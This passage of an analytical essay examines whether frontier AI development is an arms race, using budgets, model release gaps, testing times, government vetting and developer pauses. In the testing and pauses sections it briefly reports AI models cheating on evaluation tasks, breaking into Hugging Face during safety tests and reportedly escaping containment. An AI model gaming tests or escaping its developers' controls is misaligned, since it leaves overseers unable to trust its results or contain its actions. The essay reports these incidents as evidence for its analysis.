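Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applied Wallace's definition to military AI in 2021 and concluded that there was no arms race. The United States and China arguably meet some of its criteria, since they are roughly comparable powers whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", decided by which military can put the technology to use.

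The conclusion may be right, but this evidence cannot establish it. Wallace's threshold concerns the growth of military spending, while 0.7% is a share of one year's budget. AI is also too small a part of that budget to have pushed its growth past the threshold. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10% through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to increase its AI spending fifteenfold in one year. Even an intense race confined to military AI would have left the total almost unchanged. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in the number of weapons from races in their quality, and total budgets are a much better measure of the first kind.

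Scharre argues that competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond, and all of them may end up worse off without any surge in spending. Militaries might automate decisions to keep pace with faster opponents until commanders lose control of events, or they might field AI before testing it properly. Scharre's example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case also shows that testing can be cut short without a race.

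Others reply that the definition is too narrow. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a University of Chicago thesis from June 2026, distinguishes three kinds of arms race: latent races for resources such as chips, computing power and talent; conventional races for weapons; and existential races, which governments present as necessary for survival. It finds elements of all three between the United States and China but classifies their AI competition as mainly latent. The latent category covers the contest over chips, which Scharre's budget test misses. But countries also compete for chips and talent to get rich, so a latent race is harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial policy.

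A statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a stronger reply. Lawfare reports that, when ordering the use of AI in a range of military systems, he said that military AI would be a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Accepting more danger to outpace a rival is racing, regardless of how much money is spent. But the statement shows only an intention, and finding out whether the armed forces acted on it would require their testing records.

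### Where the analogy fails

Analysts of earlier arms races could count battleships and missiles. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, argues that AI has no equivalent, and that there are so many AI statistics, with so little agreement about them, that a careful selection can support any story. Military data have problems too. Existing estimates of military spending have gaps and contradict each other, and Barnum and colleagues built a new dataset in 2025 to reconcile them, according to ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*. But battleships could be counted the same way each year, whereas a benchmark that separates the best AI models today may be too easy for all of them in a year.

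Lewis also stresses that AI competition consists largely of private companies seeking profit, and proposes revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. These measures could show who is winning, but not how intense the race is.

Private ownership causes a deeper problem for Richardson's equations. The drag term −*ax* represents the burden of weapons on a government's budget. A successful AI model, however, brings in revenue and attracts investors, so a developer that has spent more may find it easier to spend more again. This would make *a* close to zero or even negative. If *a* is negative, spending accelerates without limit even when *k* is zero, meaning the developer ignores its rivals. Runaway growth would suggest an unstable arms race between two states, but in AI it could come from a single profitable company with no competitors.

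## Measuring the gaps between frontier releases

Release dates are easier to collect than any other indicator of racing, because developers announce them. But developers also choose their models' names, which are a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but scored five points lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same name between March and June 2025.

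### Which releases count

A model's score on a capability index is a better test of whether it counts as a frontier release than its name. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical model that gives more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks, meaning those on which capable models do badly. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

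At that pace, scores rise 3.5 points in three months, so a model can be counted as a frontier release if it scores no more than 3.5 points below the best model available when it comes out. Several such models from one developer on the same day count as one release. The release date is the first day the general public could use the model, and a separate column should record any earlier access for selected partners.

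Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026 yield 44 frontier releases under this rule, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-August 2026. OpenAI made 19 of them, Anthropic 11 and Google seven. DeepSeek and Alibaba made two each, and Meta, Mistral and SpaceXAI (then called xAI) made one each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the only model from the July 2026 cluster that qualifies. The Meta and SpaceXAI models released that week were more than eight points behind the leader, or about seven months of progress at the current pace.

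The table gives the median gap in days, with the number of gaps in brackets. Each gap counts toward the year it ended. The table has no column for 2023 because GPT-4 was that year's only frontier release.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 26 (16) | 16 (18) | 15 (9) |
| OpenAI | 66 (7) | 55 (7) | 53 (4) |
| Anthropic | 118 (2) | 91 (4) | 62 (4) |
| Google | 211 (1) | 88 (4) | 64 (1) |

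The industry's median gap fell sharply between 2024 and 2025 and then hardly changed. Anthropic's has nearly halved since 2024, while OpenAI's has shortened only a little. Google's median for 2026 is misleading because it leaves out the gap still open on August 13, when Google had gone 175 days without a release that met the threshold. Analysts should therefore always report any open gap next to the median.

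These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were each about 3.1 points behind the leader at release. A threshold of 3.0 points would exclude all three, and Anthropic would appear to have released nothing at the frontier for 346 days. Anyone publishing such a series should show it at several thresholds.

The dates are also less reliable than they look. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled "Nov 2023" under January 25, 2024. Dating it to November would shorten the longest gap in the series, 317 days, by at least eight weeks.

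### Shorter gaps and smaller steps

A developer can shorten its release gaps without going any faster, by releasing the same progress in smaller pieces. OpenAI's best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and by 12.4 in 2025, while its median gap fell from 66 days to 55. It released more often and progressed less. (The 2024 figure includes the jump from its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.)

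Anthropic's shorter gaps reflect faster progress. Its best score rose by about 14 points a year between October 2024 and November 2025, and by about 19 points a year from then until late July 2026. The speedup could be a reaction to OpenAI, but more computing power or better research tools would have the same effect.

Reports of release gaps should therefore always include the capability gained per release. If gaps shorten but the annual capability gain stays the same, the developer has probably changed its marketing or its release process. That may still be a response to competitors, since a company that releases every two months is less likely to look out of date, but it changes how the company presents its progress rather than how fast it develops models.

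### Who leads, and for how long

Of the 44 releases, 18 set a new record on the index. The lead passed from one developer to another nine times. The table lists GPT-4 and the model that took the lead each time, with the number of days before another developer released a model that scored at least as high.

| Date | New leader | Developer | Margin over old record | Days until a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
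| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | – | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.3 | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.1 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.2 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 6.6 | 130 |
| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.0 | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.4 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.8 | 23 |
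| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.0 | 126 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.8 | more than 65 |

The last column measures lead time. Across all the records, including those where a leader extended its own lead, the median was 78 days for models released in 2024 and 103 days for 2025. For 2026 it will be between 81 and 104 days, depending on when a rival matched Fable 5. No model since has matched GPT-4's lead of nearly a year, but lead times have not shrunk since 2024. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more risk when its lead is smaller, so a steady lead time gives no reason to think this particular pressure has grown.

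Most of the lead changes are within the index's margin of error. In eight of the nine, the new leader's 90% interval overlaps with the old leader's; the exception is o1-mini. Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch AI table that ends in December 2025, but 0.25 points behind it in the September 2026 table. The two tables also give different dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changes Google's time in the lead in spring 2025 from seven days to 16.

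Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 lead changes up to November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174 points. Globaia uses a later recalculation of the index, in which GPT-4 scores 122 instead of 126, so it is risky to subtract the earlier count from this one and infer a quick pace of three changes in three months.

Developers' willingness to release their most expensive models also affects who appears to lead. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, which discusses METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, notes that Anthropic and Google rarely release models that spend a long time computing each answer, while OpenAI is willing to. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, which is one of these models, OpenAI's lead over Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 would have been 0.25 points instead of 2.0.

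The same method can check developers' claims about their own models. When DeepSeek's V4 model came out in April 2026, the company said it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had passed with GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about four months behind the leader on the ECI.

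### A test for clustering

If developers time their releases in response to each other, rivals' release dates should fall close together more often than they would by chance. With so many releases, some will fall close together anyway, so the analyst needs to know how many to expect by chance.

A permutation test can check whether OpenAI and Anthropic release frontier models close together more often than chance would predict. From January 1, 2025 to August 13, 2026, a window of 590 days, OpenAI had 11 frontier releases and Anthropic had eight. The test counts the pairs in which the two companies released within three days of each other. It then shifts all of Anthropic's dates forward by the same random number of days, moving any date that passes the end of the window back to the beginning, and counts again. This is repeated many times. The shifts preserve each company's spacing between releases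 and break only the connection between the two calendars. The p-value is the share of shifts that produce at least as many close pairs as the real calendar.

The real calendar has two close pairs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on February 5, 2026. With only two companies, there are just 590 possible shifts, few enough to check them all instead of drawing at random. Of these, 171 produce two or more close pairs, a p-value of 0.29. Two close pairs are therefore unremarkable for companies that release this often, even though the same-day releases in February look deliberate.

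Adding Google and widening the limit to seven days gives seven close pairs, against 4.7 expected by chance. The difference is a little over one standard deviation, which is weak evidence at best. The analyst has to fix the limit in advance, as with the time windows in studies of arms races.

The test can easily miss real clustering. OpenAI and Anthropic had two close pairs and would have needed four to bring the p-value below 0.05. The test can also find clustering unrelated to rivalry. No developer made a frontier release between December 17, 2025 and February 5, 2026, perhaps partly because of the holidays. Shared quiet periods like this concentrate developers' releases in the same remaining weeks, and the random shifts don't account for this.

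Even a clear positive result would show only that companies adjust their release dates, perhaps to share or steal publicity. Any changes to the models themselves in response to a rival's release would appear months later, if at all, so a test limited to gaps of a few days cannot detect them.

### Previews and government limits

A single release date works badly for a model that reaches different people at different times. Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, then gave it to a limited group of partners through the Project Glasswing programme. Four months later the public still could not use it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI had not published an official score for it. The model is missing from the September table, so a series based on that table omits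 what may have been the most important model of the spring.

Governments can also affect release dates. OpenAI's gap before GPT-5.6 was 77 days, its longest since 2024, and included the period of limited access that the US government had requested. Someone looking only at the dates might conclude that OpenAI was slowing down. The government also placed export controls on Claude Fable to delay it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Epoch AI's table lists only one date for Fable, June 9, and doesn't show that the model was later rolled back temporarily.

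The partner-access column deals with part of this problem, but shelved models have no date to record. A gap between first outside access and public release can reflect caution, a government request or a shortage of chips to serve customers, so each reason needs its own code.

### The lag between internal and public models

Public dates also miss the period in which only the developer's staff can use a model. Outsiders seldom learn how long this period lasts, but METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report charts scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, for the company's public models and for internal snapshots, which are versions of models in use inside the company. The chart dates each snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which is close to the date needed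 for Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), used the chart to compare the best internal and best public model on each day from late February to late September. The internal model was ahead by about five points on average, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Fable was rolled back. Globaia reports METR's estimates of the rate of progress as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. Five points is about nine weeks of progress at the newer rate and four months at the older one.

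A different reading of the chart gives a much shorter lag. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal snapshots have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the newer rate. dprkay's figure is the gap on days when Anthropic had just released a model, when it should be smallest, while Brinton's average also includes the long wait for Mythos. The average is more useful for judging how long rivals are unaware of a lab's progress, although it comes from one company over seven months and one unusual model strongly affects it.

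Some models are used only inside the company that built them. One of Anthropic's, known only as Model 2, scored 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. The commentary suggests that this understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have given a model meant for its own research the general skills that raise benchmark scores. If so, measuring the lag in index points will understate it for the models that matter most in a race to automate research.

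The public record understates a developer's pace only while the lag between internal use and release is growing. If every model came out exactly three months after staff began using it, the public would see the same progress at the same speed, three months late. If the lag grew from one month to three over a year, the public would see 10 months of internal progress in 12 months.

There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace, could fit the public models alone but not the internal ones. Anthropic had estimated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate, which includes newer unreleased models, is 1.9 times. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay also finds that a jump combined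 with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The lag is also hard to interpret as a sign of racing. A developer might hold a model back because it is dangerous, or because it wants to use the model for research before competitors can copy it. A short lag could mean openness or a rush for customers. Brinton thinks the lag intensifies the race and would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favours a short lag, but concedes that releasing a model helps competitors, who can use it in their research or train their own models on its outputs.

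Knowing a second date for every model, the day when most of the developer's staff could first use it, would help most. METR's chart shows that a company can disclose this date without revealing how it built the model. The date may soon be needed more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the gap between public releases would grow without limit, however hard they were racing.

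## Measuring the time given to testing before release

A developer that has finished training a model can still release it sooner by cutting pre-deployment testing, so commentators often cite rushed testing as evidence of a race. However, they use "testing time" to mean four different quantities.

The broadest measure of testing time is the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, but developers seldom publish the date they finished. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to assume that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release.

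The number of days an outside tester had access is easier to find, but it doesn't show how long the developer's own staff spent testing. Hours of expert work measure effort better, since ten people testing for three days do about twice as much work as one person testing for two weeks. Even testers with plenty of time may not be able to use it. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside researchers often share a single connection to a model and quickly hit its usage limit.

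The last quantity is how closely the tested version matches the released one. Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version saved while development continues. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 differed from that preview.

### The Financial Times report

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One source said that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only two months into their work (Windows Central).

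The sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking whether extra training could make its models more useful for harmful purposes such as developing biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee said that testing checkpoints instead of final models was bad practice.

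OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework and said its safety practices were rigorous.

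Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The story appeared five days before o3's release, so the sources were describing recent work. But "just days" is vague, and testers might have had days with a nearly final version after weeks with earlier ones.

GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline. No rival matched it for 352 days, so OpenAI was under less pressure to hurry than in 2025. The fall from six months to days is consistent with rivalry shortening testing. But GPT-4's testers also had fewer established tests, so they would have needed longer than later testers even without rivals. A danger that took two months to find in GPT-4 should take less time to find in its successors, because testers know to look for it. An unfamiliar danger might still take two months to find, in which case testers with a week would miss it.

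The 2024 launch of GPT-4o is older but more specific evidence. OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The order of events suggests that OpenAI had set the launch date without waiting for the results, which could not be seen from a count of testing days. It doesn't show that a rival caused the rush, and the launch predates OpenAI's current procedures.

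### What testers have disclosed

Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with their models. These and evaluators' reports at least name the model and the tester. The table combines OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the Longterm Wiki copy of METR's note on GPT-4.5, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's stated limits for o3 come from TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The GPT-5 row relies on remarks by METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, and on OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

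| Release | Tester | Time | Version | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release | Earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Work spanned 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Short time; only simple software for running the model as an agent |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research, which tests for deception | No dates | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Further checks of the models' reasoning might help |
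| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | No dates | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Only an early version of the safeguards |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | "A lot more access" than usual | Early checkpoints | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | No figure | METR also used an earlier checkpoint | Relied on OpenAI's assurances without verifying them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No dates | Final checkpoint | Cheating by the model made the results unreliable |

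Only two of these five releases have a figure in days, and those two measure different things. The week for GPT-4.5 is the time between METR's first access and the release, while the 15 days for o3 are the period over which METR worked. Neither figure shows how many hours METR worked or how long OpenAI's own staff tested. The table has no figure for 2026, so it can't show a trend up to the present.

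The 2025 rows don't fit a steady decline. METR went from a week with GPT-4.5 to 15 days of work on o3, and then to what Barnes called a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5. The Financial Times's sources said that testers had just days for o3, which seems to conflict with METR's 15 days, but both accounts could be accurate if other testers got less time than METR. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks, so the pressure may have returned.

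Most frontier releases don't appear in the table. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its joint reports with developers on six releases between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. In that period, 27 releases met the capability threshold used above for release gaps. Even if all six were among them, the joint reports would cover only 22%. Five of the six reports are on OpenAI models and one is on an Anthropic model, so they are of little use for comparing developers. The dates on METR's list can't supply the missing testing times either, because they are publication dates. METR published its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after the model came out.

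Testers may also understate their difficulties. OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get its approval before publishing work based on its unreleased models. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary.

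### Government vetting before release

Since mid-2026 the US government has also influenced how long a finished model waits for release. In May, CAISI reached agreements with developers to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

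Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government only a few days. The period also ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before public release. An analyst who recorded 30 days for every model in the programme would therefore be recording the upper limit instead of the actual testing time.

The order's history may be better evidence of racing than the review period. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review. The Next Web reports that Trump cancelled its signing on May 21 over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". This is unusually direct evidence linking a shorter review to competition, though the competition is between countries and the order may have changed for other reasons too.

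The government finished the framework in August but has not published it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, so it adds no testing time for open-weight ones. Axios also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release, which would reduce the checkpoint problem. The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. If this limit applies to the developer's own staff, the review would reduce the head start from secret internal use that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

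Outsiders can't measure most of this testing time. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not say which companies participate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

GPT-5.6 is a rare case where the dates are public. The limited preview began on June 26, Axios reported on July 8 that the government had approved a broad launch, and the public release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview. Altman had called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could, so the delay was not OpenAI's choice.

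Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the time between finishing a model and releasing it now depends on government pressure as well as competition. Analysts should therefore treat figures from before and after June 2026 as separate series.

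### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, but required them during development only for models that reached the Critical level. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now requires an alignment evaluation, which checks for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, before staff can use such models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

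These reviews cover the internal use that release dates miss, but they can't be converted into days because OpenAI has not said how long each must last. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expected OpenAI's changes to lengthen its release cycles. Reviews, pauses in training or repairs after a failed test could each lengthen a cycle, but they are not equally good evidence of restraint.

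OpenAI also released Astra in stages. According to The Next Web (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. OpenAI may therefore learn about problems the first users find before most people can use the model.

### Whether shorter testing means racing

Testing can take fewer days for reasons unrelated to rivals. One is automation, as OpenAI argued. For Astra, the company ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, far more than people could check by hand in a few weeks. It also reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing to check whether the new model resisted them.

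Evaluators can also build on earlier findings. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to check that the model was only a small improvement. This should take less time than assessing whether a wholly new model is safe, because the question is narrower.

Testing during training can shorten the final testing period and still improve safety, so a long test of a finished model is not always safer than a short one that follows months of checks. After evaluating o3, METR argued that tests of a fully trained model give only limited assurance. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

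Evaluators may learn less from the same number of days of testing as models improve. In 2024 METR spent about ten days with early versions of o1 and still could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities, partly because many of the models' failures looked fixable. Another problem is that METR's later estimates of models' time horizons depend on whether it counts tasks on which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

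| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate by about 40%, too little to change METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the estimate at least 24 times as high, and METR considered none of its figures for that model robust. To resolve this, METR would have to design harder tasks that are difficult to cheat on, which takes time and money. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If developers gave testers the same two weeks for every model, testing would become less informative with no change in the measured time.

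A record of which tests a developer ran, on which version, and with how many hours of work would help separate these explanations. If automation is the main reason for shorter testing, the developer should complete at least the same tests in fewer days. The Financial Times' sources described less thorough testing and fewer resources, so automation alone does not explain what they saw. If the developer moved testing earlier, total hours should stay the same or rise even as the final testing period shrinks.

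A developer that is racing should cut tests or testing hours when a rival is about to release, and restore them when the pressure eases. The most direct public evidence is the newspaper's report that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report relies on anonymous sources and covers only one moment, so it supports the conclusion that rivalry shortened testing in early 2025 but does not show how much testing time changes in response to rivals.

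## Reading delays, pauses and withheld models

A developer with rivals close behind should be very reluctant to lose time, since they can use it to catch up or pull ahead. If the developer still delays, pauses or withholds a model, and loses revenue or position as a result, the race is probably less intense than it looked.

The strength of the evidence depends on what a developer under strong pressure would have done in the same situation. Suppose that after a worrying test, a developer under weak pressure would pause 60% of the time and one under strong pressure 20% of the time. A pause then triples the odds that the pressure is weak. If a government had ordered the pause, both developers would have obeyed, and the odds would not change.

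### The cases of 2026

Several of the cases followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume in stages.

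On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

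The table lists the main cases. The August rows draw on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave the dates of its second pause in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. The Anthropic rows draw on Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) and Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

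| Developer and date | What it held back | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capability | Research that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No start date given | The same, plus a need for more evidence of alignment | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
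| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, reported September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Permanent | The model fell short in alignment tests | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security for the weights and better alignment | Sales of current models, and other research |
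| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each model that "advances the frontier" in research to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | A first step toward a limit on recursive self-improvement | Other uses of the model |

OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem, and the company later paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. When training resumed in October, the company barred internet access for frontier-model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

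The table leaves out delays that the US government asked for or imposed, such as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the export controls on Claude Fable, because they show the government's power over developers rather than developers' willingness to give up time.

Most of these cases would not have shown up in release dates. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, yet the model came out in the first 11 days of September, 54 to 64 days after GPT-5.6, compared with a median gap of 53 days between OpenAI's frontier releases earlier in the year. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect, but customers still waited only about two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

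### Sizing a delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Epoch AI's scores support the comparison among American companies. The median record-setting model of 2025 kept its lead for 103 days, and six weeks is about 40% of that. The industry has recently gained 14 points a year on the index, or 1.6 points in six weeks, which is twice the margin by which Claude Fable 5 took the record in June. A company that actually lost six weeks of progress could easily lose first place.

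The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 42-day delay will have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model puts the median effect at two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two figures measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, which matters commercially because customers can switch to whichever model is best that month. If the next Claude model is six weeks late, rivals have six more weeks to win their business. Lifland's figure is about capability progress. Anthropic is delaying only one pre-training run, so its researchers can still run experiments, improve their training methods and do further post-training on existing models. When the run starts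 in January, it can use what they have learned, which makes up for much of the lost time.

Six weeks is therefore also an upper estimate of how far the delay will set Anthropic back commercially. The setback will be smaller if better methods make the January run faster or the resulting model stronger. Analysts should therefore record how long the delay lasted, when the delayed model came out and how capable it is.

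According to the same model, the 14-day waiting period matters more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it in place throughout the "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It would then push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay happens only once, while the waiting period applies to each new frontier model and interrupts the step in which one model helps build the next.

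Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model. Anthropic's own commitment is an experiment by one company, and someone at Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier.

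Amodei benefits if the delay looks like a large sacrifice, while the AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and so has a reason to present six weeks as too little. Anyone who cites either figure should say what it measures.

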